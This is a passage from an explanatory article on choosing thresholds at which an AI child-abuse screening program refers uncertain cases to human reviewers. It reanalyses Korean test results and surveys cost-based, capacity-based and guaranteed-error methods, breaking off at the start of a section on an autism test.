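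Chow's rule would therefore refer too few sessions. Suppose an office considers one wrong label as bad as 20 reviews and applies the rule to each session's least certain label. The rule then refers the sessions with a confidence below 0.95, a little over 40, and leaves about 20 of the 30 errors in place. The observed error rates would justify more reviews, because even in sessions 121 to 181 a perfect counsellor would find at least one error in every 15 or so sessions.

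### When a slice is worth sending

Real counsellors make mistakes too, so a review can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a slice contains $m$ sessions, the model is wrong in a share $e$ of them and the reviewer would be wrong in a share $r$. If the program decides, the slice contains $em$ errors. If the reviewer decides, it contains $rm$. Sending the slice therefore changes the number of errors by

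$$(r - e)\,m$$

Sending a slice to reviewers reduces errors only if the model errs there more often than the reviewer does ($e > r$). It is worth the cost only if $e - r$ also exceeds the cost of a review, measured in errors. Chow's simple rule is the special case in which $r$ is zero.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the program overall can still improve the result if they make fewer errors than it does in the sessions they review. Qwen gets 90.7% of sessions completely right, so a counsellor who gets 90% right would do slightly worse across all 321 sessions. But in the 20 least certain sessions, Qwen makes eight errors, and the counsellor would make about two.

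Sending the first slice to these counsellors prevents six errors. Sending the second, sessions 21 to 40, adds one, because Qwen made one error there and the counsellor would make two. Sending the third prevents four. An office with a single threshold can't send the third slice without the second, so it has to choose the threshold that prevents the most errors overall.

If counsellors are right 80% of the time, having them review the first group of sessions still prevents four errors. In the next 100 sessions, the model makes 15 to 18 errors and the counsellors would make about 20, so reviewing them all would add about two to five errors and take up counsellors' time.

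A counsellor who gets 80% of sessions right is better than that figure suggests, because a session counts as right only if all four labels are. If errors on the four labels are independent, 80% accuracy per session requires 94.6% accuracy on each label, and 90% requires 97.4%. Moon and colleagues assumed these session accuracies rather than measuring them. They also applied the same accuracy to every pending session, although sessions that are hard for the program may be hard for counsellors too. Which scenario is realistic depends on how often experts agree on such cases.

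### The published results for imperfect counsellors

The slice rule also gives a formula for the whole test. If counsellors are wrong in a share $r$ of the sessions they review, then

$$\text{exact match} = \text{exact match with perfect counsellors} - r \times \text{pending share}$$

With 6.23% of sessions pending and 90% accurate counsellors, this is 0.932 − 0.1 × 0.0623, or 0.926. The published figure is 0.925, and rounding explains the difference. The formula also reproduces all the results for Polyglot, the other model in the test. It fails for Qwen in the middle of the range:

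| Pending share | 90% accurate: published | 90% accurate: formula | 80% accurate: published | 80% accurate: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| 6.23% | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.919 | 0.920 |
| 12.46% | 0.922 | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| 18.69% | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| 25.23% | 0.953 | 0.938 | 0.928 | 0.913 |
| 31.15% | 0.953 | 0.941 | 0.922 | 0.910 |
| 37.38% | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
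| 44.24% | 0.946 | 0.947 | 0.902 | 0.903 |
| 56.39% | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.887 | 0.887 |

The largest gap is at 25.23% pending, where the published figures are about 0.015 too high for the formula. That is about five sessions.

The gap changes which threshold looks best. For counsellors who are right 80% of the time, the published results peak at 0.928 with about 25% of sessions pending, but by the formula the peak is 0.920 with about 6% pending. For counsellors who are right 90% of the time, the best share of pending sessions rises from between 25% and 31% in the published results to about 37% by the formula, or to about 44% if the 0.978 under the entropy threshold is right. The best workload therefore looks similar for both groups in the published results, while the formula gives the less accurate counsellors far fewer cases.

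Either set of figures could contain the mistake. With 25.23% of sessions pending, the published results for 90% and 80% accurate counsellors both imply that perfect counsellors would give an exact match of 0.978, or seven wrong sessions. The published figure for perfect counsellors is 0.963, or 12 wrong sessions. Because the two results for imperfect counsellors agree, 0.963 might be the wrong figure.

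Another column in Moon and colleagues' table can help to decide. It lists the macro-F1 score with perfect counsellors. F1 combines missed abuse and false alarms in one number for each type of abuse:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correctly detected}}{2 \times \text{correctly detected} + \text{missed} + \text{false alarms}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four types of abuse. An error on neglect lowers it more than an error on emotional abuse, because the test set has fewer neglected children. With seven wrong sessions, the lowest possible macro-F1 is about 0.976, even if all seven include an error on neglect. The published score is 0.974, which is too low for seven wrong sessions but consistent with 12. This supports the figure for perfect counsellors, and therefore also the best pending share of about 6% for counsellors who are 80% accurate.

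Exact match with 120 sessions pending is more likely to have been 0.978 than 0.988, although the results for imperfect counsellors alone suggest that 0.978 is a misprint. Macro-F1 rises from 0.988 with 120 sessions pending to 0.996 with 142. If exact match was already 0.988 at 120, the next 22 sessions contained only one error, and correcting it could raise macro-F1 by no more than about 0.005. If exact match was 0.978, they contained four errors, which is enough to explain the rise. Sessions 101 to 120 therefore probably contained two errors instead of five.

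One possible explanation is that the results for imperfect counsellors come from a different run of the model. The code is public and the dataset is available from AI-Hub, the Korean government's data platform, so other researchers could check this.

The best share of 6% is not precise either. By the formula, counsellors who are 80% accurate do almost as well with 19% of sessions pending as with 6%, a difference of about one session in 321. It is safer to conclude that these counsellors clearly help with the 20 least certain sessions and make little difference, or do slight harm, beyond that.

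### What the shares mean for a counsellor's month

Moon and colleagues put the workload of a Korean counsellor at 76 cases a month. The following numbers are only illustrative, and assume that CACAD interviews every child and that the share of uncertain sessions is the same as in the test.

| Pending share | Reviews per counsellor per month |
|---|---|
| 6.23% | about 5 |
| 25.23% | about 19 |
| 53.58% (entropy, no errors left in the test) | about 41 |

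A fixed threshold does not limit the number of reviews, so it would vary from month to month. With an average of 19 a month, chance alone would produce about 12 to 27 in most months. A small change in the model's confidence could have a larger effect, because 100 of the 321 test sessions lie between the thresholds of 0.9805 and 0.998. A shift of less than two percentage points could therefore more than double the number of reviews.

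Reviewing uncertain cases is only part of the counsellors' work. In the test set, 150 of the 321 children had at least one abuse label, and these children need help even if the program is certain about them. Moon and colleagues recommend that the program promptly report high-risk cases as well as uncertain ones, and that counsellors be able to follow every session live. Their workload figures for the thresholds don't include responding to high-risk reports or following sessions.

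The 76 cases reflect an arrangement that has since changed. In 2020, private child protection agencies investigated reports, decided whether abuse had occurred and worked with the families. From October 2020, municipal officials took over the investigations and decisions, and the agencies continued only to work with families (강, 정 and colleagues, 2026, *아동보호체계 내 재학대 발생에 대한 실무자들의 인식과 경험에 관한 연구*, an interview study of Korean child protection staff). Today one of these officials would probably decide a pending case.

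Official caseloads look much smaller because the ministry counts them by the year. The ministry recommends one official for every 50 reports a year, according to the newspaper article 세계일보's *[단독] 아동학대 신고 느는데… 전담공무원 ‘태부족’*. Sejong, the worst-staffed region, had 79.5 reports per official. The country has 892 officials, according to another newspaper article, 아시아투데이's *[취재후일담] 조사 확대되지만…반복되는 아동학대 대응 한계*. Reports of suspected abuse rose to 63,166 in 2025, according to 이 (2026), in *아동학대 신고 5회 이상 아동 1,741명…같은 가해자 재신고 3년 새 2.4배*. That is about 71 reports per official per year. With 25% pending, each official would review about 18 sessions a year, and with 54%, about 38. The numbers in the illustration are nearly the same, but per month.

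The officials may still have little time to spare. They go out to investigate as soon as a report arrives, and one Seoul official told 세계일보 that a team of five covers nights and weekends without days off afterwards. The time CACAD would save depends on what a review involves. Reading a transcript might take minutes, but a second interview or home visit could take as long as the work the program was meant to replace. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model the cost of referrals or the staff available at each institution.

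### Limits of the threshold test

Moon and colleagues appear to have set the thresholds on the same 321 sessions they used to measure the results. Most of the thresholds leave almost exactly a multiple of 20 sessions pending, which would be unlikely if they had been set on other data. The entropy thresholds follow this pattern up to 160 sessions and then stop at 172, apparently because the last error was at that point. In new sessions, the last error would be at a different point. An office would have to choose its threshold on one set of cases and test it on another, and some methods can then guarantee a maximum error rate.

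The program's true error rate could also be above zero, even though it made no errors in the test. With 172 sessions pending, the program decides 149. If its true error rate among such sessions is $e$, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-e)^{149}$. This falls to 5% when $e$ is about 2%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2% at the usual 95% level. For a counsellor with 76 cases a month, the program would decide about 35, and a 2% error rate would mean about eight wrong sessions a year. The 2% limit assumes that the researchers fixed the threshold in advance, but they seem to have placed it just beyond the last error, so the true rate could be higher.

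Exact match counts missed abuse and false alarms alike, and Moon and colleagues do not report how many of Qwen's 16 cases of missed abuse and 15 false alarms remain at each threshold. The 12 sessions still wrong at 25% pending could all be missed abuse or all be false alarms. An office that cares more about missed abuse might accept a threshold that leaves more false alarms if it misses fewer abused children.

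Exact match can also make an error look worse than it is. If the program detects that a child's father beats her but misses the emotional abuse, the session counts as wrong, but someone would still follow up the beatings and might well discover the rest. Missing the abuse entirely is more dangerous, and the published figures don't show how many errors were of this kind.

With 142 sessions pending, the three most confidently wrong sessions remain, and macro-F1 is 0.996. An error on neglect would lower the score below that, so none of the three can involve neglect, and at least two must involve emotional abuse. Stricter thresholds would therefore mostly find the last errors on emotional abuse. Missed cases and false alarms affect the score almost equally, so it can't show whether the extra reviews would protect children or spare families a false accusation.

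The live evaluation of CACAD tested its questions, not the review threshold, and no children took part. The program took 5.9 to 9.0 seconds per turn, and Moon and colleagues warn that real children might lose interest or leave. Unfinished interviews would contain less information, which could leave more sessions pending or, if the model's confidence stays high, cause more errors in the cases it decides alone.

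The program also analyses only text, so it misses pauses, crying and tone of voice. A counsellor who reviews only the transcript misses them too, so 90% accuracy may be harder to reach than in a conversation with the child.

A review threshold is too slow for emergencies because the program calculates its uncertainty only after the interview has ended. If a child mentions suicide halfway through, a counsellor needs to know immediately, even if the program's uncertainty about the abuse is low. Moon and colleagues propose a separate rule that would call in an expert as soon as particular words come up during the interview, but they have not yet built it.

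## Ways to calculate a review threshold

The Korean test shows how errors fall as counsellors review more sessions, but an office can't choose a threshold from that alone. It can calculate one from the harm errors cause and the work reviews require, from the number of reviews its staff can do, or from the highest error rate it will accept.

### From the costs of errors and reviews

Chow's simple rule uses one cost for every error. If missed abuse and false alarms have different costs, the same reasoning gives two thresholds on the probability of abuse, $p$. Let a review cost $C_R$, missed abuse $C_M$ and a false alarm $C_F$. Answering "no abuse" has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$, because the answer is wrong with probability $p$. Answering "abuse" has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$. "No abuse" is cheaper than a review if $p$ is below $C_R/C_M$, and "abuse" is cheaper if $p$ is above $1-C_R/C_F$.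 A case should therefore go to a reviewer if

$$\frac{C_R}{C_M} \le p \le 1-\frac{C_R}{C_F}$$

Suppose a review costs 1, missed abuse 100 and a false alarm 20. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The thresholds are then 1/100, or 1%, and 1 − 1/20, or 95%:

| Probability of abuse | Cost of "no abuse" | Cost of "abuse" | Cost of a review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 19.9 | 1 | no abuse |
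| 5% | 5 | 19 | 1 | review |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 1 | review |
| 98% | 98 | 0.4 | 1 | abuse |

A single confidence threshold of 95% has the same upper limit, but it lets the program close any case where the chance of abuse is 5% or less. Among 1,000 children with a 4% chance, about 40 have suffered abuse. At these prices, closing all their cases costs 4,000, and reviewing them costs 1,000.

Case 9 of the ten invented cases is an abused child with a stated abuse probability of 5%. A 95% confidence threshold leaves this case to the program, while the two cost thresholds send it to a reviewer. The cost thresholds also send eight of the other nine cases to a reviewer, so protecting this child takes a lot of staff time.

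If a review costs more than about 16.7, no case is worth reviewing under these error costs. The program should then switch from "no abuse" to "abuse" when the probability of abuse reaches $C_F/(C_M+C_F)$, which is 16.7%, rather than 50%. The same switching point applies to any case the program decides because no reviewer is free.

Reviews also take time, and a delay is worse for an abused child than for a safe one. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for the two thresholds when the cost of a review depends on the true answer. If a review costs 5 for an abused child and 1 for any other, the lower threshold rises only from 1.00% to 1.04%. The upper threshold falls from 95% to 79%, because acting at once on a probable case is better than making the child wait.

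The lower threshold works well only if the program's small probabilities are accurate. If a program assigns a probability of 1% where the true rate is 5%, it will close cases that it should refer, and Qwen's confidences in the Korean test were too high in this way. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* shows that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities. It depends only on whether a case is below the lower threshold, above the upper one or in between, and a developer can train a model to predict that directly.

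Budenkotte, Apostolova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated identification of uncertain cases in deep learning-based classification*, compared two groups of networks to find uncertain brain scans for Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. They trained one group to miss as little disease as possible and the other to raise as few false alarms as possible, and counted a scan as uncertain if the groups disagreed. This flagged 21 of 490 test scans, including nine of the ten that the main classifier got wrong. Three standard uncertainty scores, set to flag the same number of scans, caught between 40% and 80% of the errors.

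### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers are always right. If they miss a share $m$ of abused children and raise a false alarm for a share $f$ of the others, the expected cost of a review becomes

$$C_R + p\,m\,C_M + (1-p)\,f\,C_F$$

Setting this equal to the cost of each automatic answer gives new thresholds:

$$p_{\text{low}} = \frac{C_R + f\,C_F}{(1-m)\,C_M + f\,C_F} \qquad p_{\text{high}} = 1-\frac{C_R + m\,C_M}{(1-f)\,C_F + m\,C_M}$$

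With the same costs as before, the range of cases that go to review shrinks quickly:

| Reviewers' error rate ($m$ and $f$) | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 95% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 75% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 61% |
| 20% | 6.0% | 42% |

The upper threshold falls furthest because a reviewer who wrongly closes an abused child's case does five times as much harm as a false alarm. When abuse is likely, even a small chance of this mistake outweighs the benefit of a second look. Most people would still object to a program that accuses a family at a probability of 61%, and those who do have probably given false alarms too little weight in the formulas. The formulas also assume that reviewers make errors equally often at every probability and work from the same file as the program. A reviewer who can visit the home should miss less abuse, which again widens the range of probabilities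 that call for review.

Doctors have long used the same calculation to decide when to order an imperfect test. Pauker and Kassirer introduced two thresholds for the probability of disease (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*). Below the "test threshold", a doctor should rule out the disease without testing, and above the "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing. If the test itself costs nothing, their formulas are the same as the ones above, with the reviewer in place of the test.

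Research on "learning to defer", which trains a program to choose between its own answer and an expert's, also counts the expert's errors. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the penalty for deferring depends on what the expert would answer. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) adds a separate penalty for asking the expert. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) gives the same rule for two models, in which a case should pass to the second model if its chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the penalty for using it.

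Reviewers' accuracy can change over time, for example when experienced staff leave. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) replaces the expert's fixed accuracy with one that depends on the date, so the best decision about whether to send the same case to a reviewer can change from month to month. In the table above, a rise in reviewers' error rate from 10% to 20% moves the thresholds from 3.3% and 61% to 6.0% and 42%. An office that never measures its reviewers' accuracy would not notice that its thresholds are out of date.

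### Who sets the costs

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) doubt that people can state such harms sensibly, giving the example of a self-driving car that must decide when to hand control back to the driver. Research on tuberculosis supports this doubt. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies that asked clinicians how probable the disease must be before they would treat it. Most answers were between 20% and 50%, but thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment were about 2% to 3%.

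A threshold of 2.5% implies that failing to treat one patient who needs it is as bad as 39 unnecessary treatments. At 25% the number falls to three, and at 50% to one. de Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating. In a Rwandan study, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

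Child protection staff may have the same tendency, because they would cause harm by making a false accusation but only fail to prevent it by missing abuse. A threshold they choose directly could therefore miss many children, while a calculated threshold could be one that no one is willing to follow.

One alternative is to infer how experts weigh the harms of errors from the decisions they make. In a South African study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, doctors read invented cases with varying probabilities of tuberculosis and chose to treat, test or do neither. Their threshold for treatment was a probability of about 3% for unstable hospital patients with possible tuberculosis of the lungs, and about 80% for stable ones. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* instead estimates thresholds from clinicians' intuitive weighing of harms. A child protection office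 could use similar invented cases, and would probably also find that the threshold depends on the child's situation, such as whether the child is a baby with a fracture or a teenager who misses meals.

Staff can say how many hours a review takes, but how many false accusations against families are acceptable to find one abused child is a political question. The authority responsible for both false accusations and missed abuse should set that number after hearing from professionals and families, and publish it. If it leaves the decision to the developer, the software will still contain a ratio that no one chose, usually one to one.

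An office that can't agree on how serious each kind of error is can instead limit the share of cases sent to review. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets separate limits for positive and negative cases, then looks for the two thresholds that best separate the remaining positive cases from the remaining negative ones.

### From the number of reviews staff can do

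The capacity method sorts recent cases from least to most certain and counts as many as the staff can review. The model's confidence in the last case counted becomes the threshold. *SelectiveNet* (2019) builds this kind of limit into training. The user states what share of cases the model should decide, and the model learns to do well on that share.

Suppose an office receives 400 cases a month and its staff can review at most 100. A threshold that sends 25% of cases to review would use all of that capacity, leaving no slack for chance variation. Cases arrive unevenly, and some reviews take longer than others. Staff can't save unused time from a slow day for a busy one, so the queue tends to grow.

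A simple queueing model shows how much room is needed. It treats the team as one reviewer who completes five cases per working day on average, with random arrivals and reviews of varying length. If the reviewer is busy for a share $\rho$ of the time, the average wait before a review starts is

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times 0.2 \text{ working days}$$

At 80% of capacity the wait is 0.8 days, at 95% it is 3.8 days, and at 100% it has no upper limit. The office might therefore aim for 80 reviews a month by setting the threshold so that 20% of cases are pending.

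If referrals rise, the office can keep the threshold and let the queue grow, or lower it and accept more errors. The following table assumes that the program is wrong in 15% of the cases it takes back from reviewers, roughly the rate for moderately uncertain sessions in the Korean test, and that reviewers would have got them all right:

| Cases per month | Same threshold: pending | Same threshold: average wait | Lower threshold: pending | Extra cases left to the program | Extra errors per month |
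|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80 | 0.8 days | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 480 | 96 | 4.8 days | 80 | 16 | 2.4 |
| 600 | 120 | grows without limit | 80 | 40 | 6 |

A 20% rise in referrals makes the wait six times as long. With a 50% rise, the backlog grows by 20 cases a month and exceeds a month's work after half a year. Lowering the threshold avoids this but adds errors, which staff are less likely to notice than a backlog because they are in cases that no one reads. An office that lets software adjust the threshold should at least report each change and the estimated number of extra errors.

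Capacity limits how many cases experts can review, so an office still has to choose which ones. Sorting by uncertainty puts cases with a probability near 50% first, but with the costs used earlier, a review prevents more harm at 17%. The better automatic answer has an expected cost of 16.6 at 17%, compared with 10 at 50%. An office can combine the capacity and cost methods by raising the cost of a review in the formula until the number of pending cases fits its capacity. If it has to raise the cost from 1 to 4, the thresholds move from 1% and 95% to 4% and 80%. The new thresholds show the effect of understaffing, since the program now closes cases with up to a 4% chance of abuse.

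When reviewers differ in skill, the office must also decide which reviewer gets each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains a program to either answer a case itself or send it to one of several experts, with a limit on each expert's workload.

### From a guaranteed error rate

An office can also start from the highest error rate it will accept among the cases the program decides. It needs a set of held-out cases, which the developer has not used for training and whose true answers are known. At a true error rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ such cases is $0.99^n$. This first falls below 5% at $n = 299$, so 299 automated cases without an error support a limit of 1% with 95% confidence. If there are errors, the office needs more cases:

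| Highest acceptable error rate | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Only cases that the program decides count towards these numbers. If the program leaves half pending, the office needs about 600 held-out cases to get 299 decided ones. The whole Korean test set had 321 cases.

The limit also has to apply to the right kind of error, because a low error rate among closed cases can still mean missing a large share of abused children. Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases, 50 of which involve abuse, and the program closes 600 cases. If 1% of those closures are wrong, the program has missed six of the 50 abused children, or 12%.

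The table applies only if the office chose its threshold before looking at the held-out cases. If it tries 20 thresholds and keeps the one with the best result, that result may be luck. Each unsafe threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing the test. If all 20 were unsafe and their results were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be up to 64%. Results from the same cases are correlated, so the real chance is lower, but the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

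The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level equally among the thresholds tested. With 20 thresholds, each is tested at 0.25%. Showing that a threshold keeps the error rate below 1% then requires 597 automated cases without an error, instead of 299.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, reduces the number of thresholds to test. It sorts the held-out cases by confidence and starts near the middle. If the upper bound on the error rate is below the target, it tries a less strict threshold. Otherwise, it tries a stricter one. Each step halves the range, so searching 1,000 held-out cases takes ten steps. Dividing the 5% allowed chance of a wrong bound across those steps raises the requirement from 299 to 528 automated cases without an error. In a test on small photographs in ten categories, with about 5,000 held-out cases,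 they set a target error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence. The program classified 79% of new photographs and misclassified 0.92% of those.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, can avoid the correction entirely by fixing the order of the tests in advance. For each threshold, the office calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the limit. It begins with the strictest threshold, moves to less strict ones as long as this chance is at most 5%, and stops at the first failure. Here is an invented example with a limit of 1%:

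| Threshold | Automated cases | Errors | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 300 | 0 | 4.9% |
| Medium | 480 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Loose | 600 | 3 | 15.0% |

The strict and medium thresholds pass and the loose one fails, so the office can use the medium one. With the Bonferroni correction, each would have to reach 1.7%, and none would pass. But the office has to choose the starting threshold carefully, because one so strict that the program decides only 100 cases can't pass even if the program makes no errors, and the procedure would stop there.

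Learn then Test also works with several limits at once. For example, an office could require that at most 1% of the cases the program closes involve abuse and at most 5% of its "abuse" answers be false alarms. A pair of thresholds passes only if it meets both limits.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that needs fewer cases. Suppose the office wants to limit the share of abused children whose cases the program closes without a review. It takes $n$ held-out cases of abused children and counts how many, $k$, the program would close at each threshold. It then chooses the least strict threshold for which

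$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit. For 1%, this takes 99 abused children if the program closes none of their cases, and 199 if it closes one. If only 2% of the children in the held-out cases have suffered abuse, 99 of them still means about 5,000 cases.

This guarantee holds only on average over many possible sets of held-out cases. The office has just one set and may be unlucky. When the researchers limited the missed share of polyp tissue in gut images to 10%, the average over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits must therefore have exceeded the limit.

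Conformal risk control also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the error being measured. The share of abused children whose cases the program closes meets this condition, but selective risk does not. Among the ten invented cases, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.92 increased selective risk from 14% to 25%. Counting reviewers' errors can also break the condition. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, the error can exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to errors that break the condition. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) does so for a fixed list of thresholds, provided there are many more held-out cases than thresholds.

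### Choosing by eye

Many medical studies plot accuracy against the threshold and choose a value from the plot. Rajaraman, Zamzmi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Segmenting Tuberculosis-Consistent Findings in Frontal Chest X-rays*, tried uncertainty thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They chose 0.7 because performance was steady up to that point and then fell. They had 66 X-rays for validation and 33 for testing, too few to be very certain that 0.7 is better than 0.6 or 0.8. They also say that the best threshold depends on the data and on expert guidance.

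Martín Vicario, Rodríguez Salas and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning for trustworthy prediction of long-term outcome after endovascular thrombectomy*, predicted how well 220 stroke patients would recover after surgeons removed a blood clot. They leave the threshold to the physician and publish the results for each option:

| Uncertainty must be below | Patients the model decides | Accuracy |
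|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 107 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 156 | 87% |
| no threshold | 220 | 76% |

Martín Vicario and colleagues call the model flawless at the strictest threshold, where it made no errors in 43 cases. Its true error rate could still be as high as 6.7% at 95% confidence, or about 11% after a Bonferroni correction for the seven thresholds they list. A table like this helps people discuss what they want from a threshold. An office should test its chosen threshold on new cases before relying on it.

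### When the cases change

All of these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as the held-out ones. In the brain-scan study, Budenkotte and colleagues also tested their method on scans that differed from the original ones. On 640 scans from a camera that produced sharper images, the main classifier made 38 errors, 37 of which were missed disease, and the uncertainty check flagged only 20 of the 38. The error rate among the scans it did not flag was 2.9%, compared with 0.2% for the original cameras. On another 645 scans, which had lower resolution, the check caught 12 of 13 errors, so the effect of a different camera or resolution is hard to predict. Budenkotte and colleagues report that the standard uncertainty scores needed a different threshold for each set of scans to flag the same share as the check.

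In child protection, the share of abused children can change even if the program and the interview stay the same. Suppose a program detects 90% of abused children (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 97% of the others (its specificity). Here is what happens with 1,000 children:

| | 30% abused | 2% abused |
|---|---|---|
| Abused children detected | 270 | 18 |
| Abused children missed | 30 | 2 |
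| False alarms | 21 | about 29 |
| "Abuse" answers that are right | 93% | 38% |
| "No abuse" answers that are wrong | 4.2% | 0.2% |

Developers might set a program's threshold using data on children whom someone has already reported, and a school might then use the program to screen all its pupils. In the Korean test set, 47% of the children had an abuse label. With a threshold based on such data, the program would flag far too many of the school's families as abusive.

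The office can correct the probabilities if abused children look the same to the program in both groups, and children who were not abused do too. The odds of abuse are $p/(1-p)$. Moving from a group where 30% of children are abused to one where 2% are divides every child's odds by 21. A stated probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which the correction reduces to 0.90 to 1, a probability of about 48%. To keep the cost thresholds at a true 1% and 95%, the office would have to set the stated thresholds at 17.5% and 99.75%. Without the correction, staff would review many children who are almost certainly safe, while the program made accusations that are wrong about half the time.

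### Types of abuse and groups of children

An office that uses a single threshold for all four types of abuse ignores differences in how many errors the model makes on each type and how bad those errors are. Qwen, for example, made most of its errors on emotional abuse and neglect. If an office considers missed sexual abuse five times as bad as other missed abuse, the lower threshold for the sexual abuse label falls from 1% to 0.2%.

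Setting a separate threshold for each label requires more data. With four labels, a limit of 1% per label allows up to 4% of children to have at least one wrong label. Keeping this at 1% of children would mean a limit of 0.25% per label, which requires 1,197 automated cases without an error for each label. Learn then Test can instead check combinations of the four thresholds against the error rate per child. But ten options for each threshold make 10,000 combinations, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them requires 1,215 cases without an error. Choosing a few combinations on other data and testing only those reduces the number of cases required.

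An average error rate can also hide what happens to particular groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models on five image and text datasets. As the models left more cases undecided, average accuracy rose in all five, but the group that started with the lowest accuracy often gained little. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, deciding only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell.

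The cause is a misleading clue that makes the model confident. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube yet, the ones who most need the diagnosis. A child protection model could go wrong similarly if most abused children in its training data had earlier reports. It might then be confident that a child without earlier reports is safe, and a stricter threshold would send other children to reviewers before that child.

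Jones and colleagues found that a threshold helped every group when they trained the models from the start to be about equally accurate for all groups. Such training requires knowing each case's group, which an office may not record. At a minimum, the office should measure errors among automated cases separately by characteristics such as age, language and disability. Each group needs its own 299 cases without an error to support a 1% limit on its error rate, so cases from small groups may have to stay with human reviewers for longer.

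### Rules that override the threshold

Whatever the uncertainty score, the program should alert a person at once if a child talks about suicide, describes a serious injury or is afraid to go home that evening.

Legal duties also take priority over the threshold. In many countries, including the United States and South Korea, the law requires teachers, doctors and certain other professionals to report suspected abuse. This duty can apply even when abuse is less likely than not. A teacher who has good reason to suspect abuse can't drop the matter because a program put the probability of abuse at 40% and classified the case as "no abuse", or delay reporting because the case is awaiting expert review.

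Pending cases also need a maximum wait, or they could sit without anyone acting on them. In the queueing model above, 29% of cases wait more than one working day when staff work at 80% of capacity. Keeping this below 5% would mean working at about half of capacity. Most offices don't have enough staff for that, so they should review the highest-risk pending cases first. A case that reaches the maximum wait should go to a supervisor or an on-call reviewer. If the program closed it automatically, the office would be relying on the program's judgment in a case the program had marked as uncertain.

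Finally, reviewers should regularly check a random sample of the cases the program decided, without seeing its answers. Otherwise the office learns of missed abuse only if someone reports the child again, and it may never discover the program's overconfident errors. Suppose the office with 400 cases a month audits 20 of the 320 that the program decides. If the error rate among those 320 has risen to 5%, a month's audit has a 64% chance of finding at least one error. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 15 months, even if the audits find no errors. Reviewers can do audits on quiet days to avoid delaying pending cases. Audits should include some new information, such as a conversation with the child, because a reviewer who reads only the same transcript may make the same mistake as the program. The office can then use the audited cases as held-out cases when it next recalculates its threshold.

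## An autism test that can return no result

CanvasDx is an American autism test for children aged 18 months to six years that returns a positive result, a negative result or no result. Diagnosing autism differs from detecting abuse because autism is a lasting developmental condition that a specialist can examine, while abuse is something another person did to the child. The comparison is still useful because CanvasDx has been through a clinical trial with children and the Korean counselling program has not.

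### Three inputs and two thresholds

The company Cognoa developed the test for family doctors and general paediatricians, who make only about 1% of autism diagnoses in the United States. A parent or other caregiver answers 18 or 21 questions in an app, depending on the child's age, and uploads two short home videos. A trained analyst watches the videos and answers 28 or 33 questions about the child's behaviour. The doctor answers another 13 or 15.

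A machine-learning model turns these 64 answers into a score between 1 and 6, according to *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, Innolitics' copy of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision summary. A score above the upper threshold means "positive for autism", and one below the lower threshold means "negative". A score in between gives "no result", which Cognoa now calls "indeterminate".

Cognoa chose its two thresholds to reach the accuracy it needed, though an office can also derive them from the harm each kind of error does. Cognoa agreed with the FDA that more than 65% of positive answers had to be right (the positive predictive value) and more than 85% of negative answers (the negative predictive value). The developers then compared pairs of thresholds on existing data, including how many children each pair would leave without an answer, and fixed their choice before the trial. The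 trial's primary objectives included measuring both predictive values and the share of children who got no result.

### The pivotal trial

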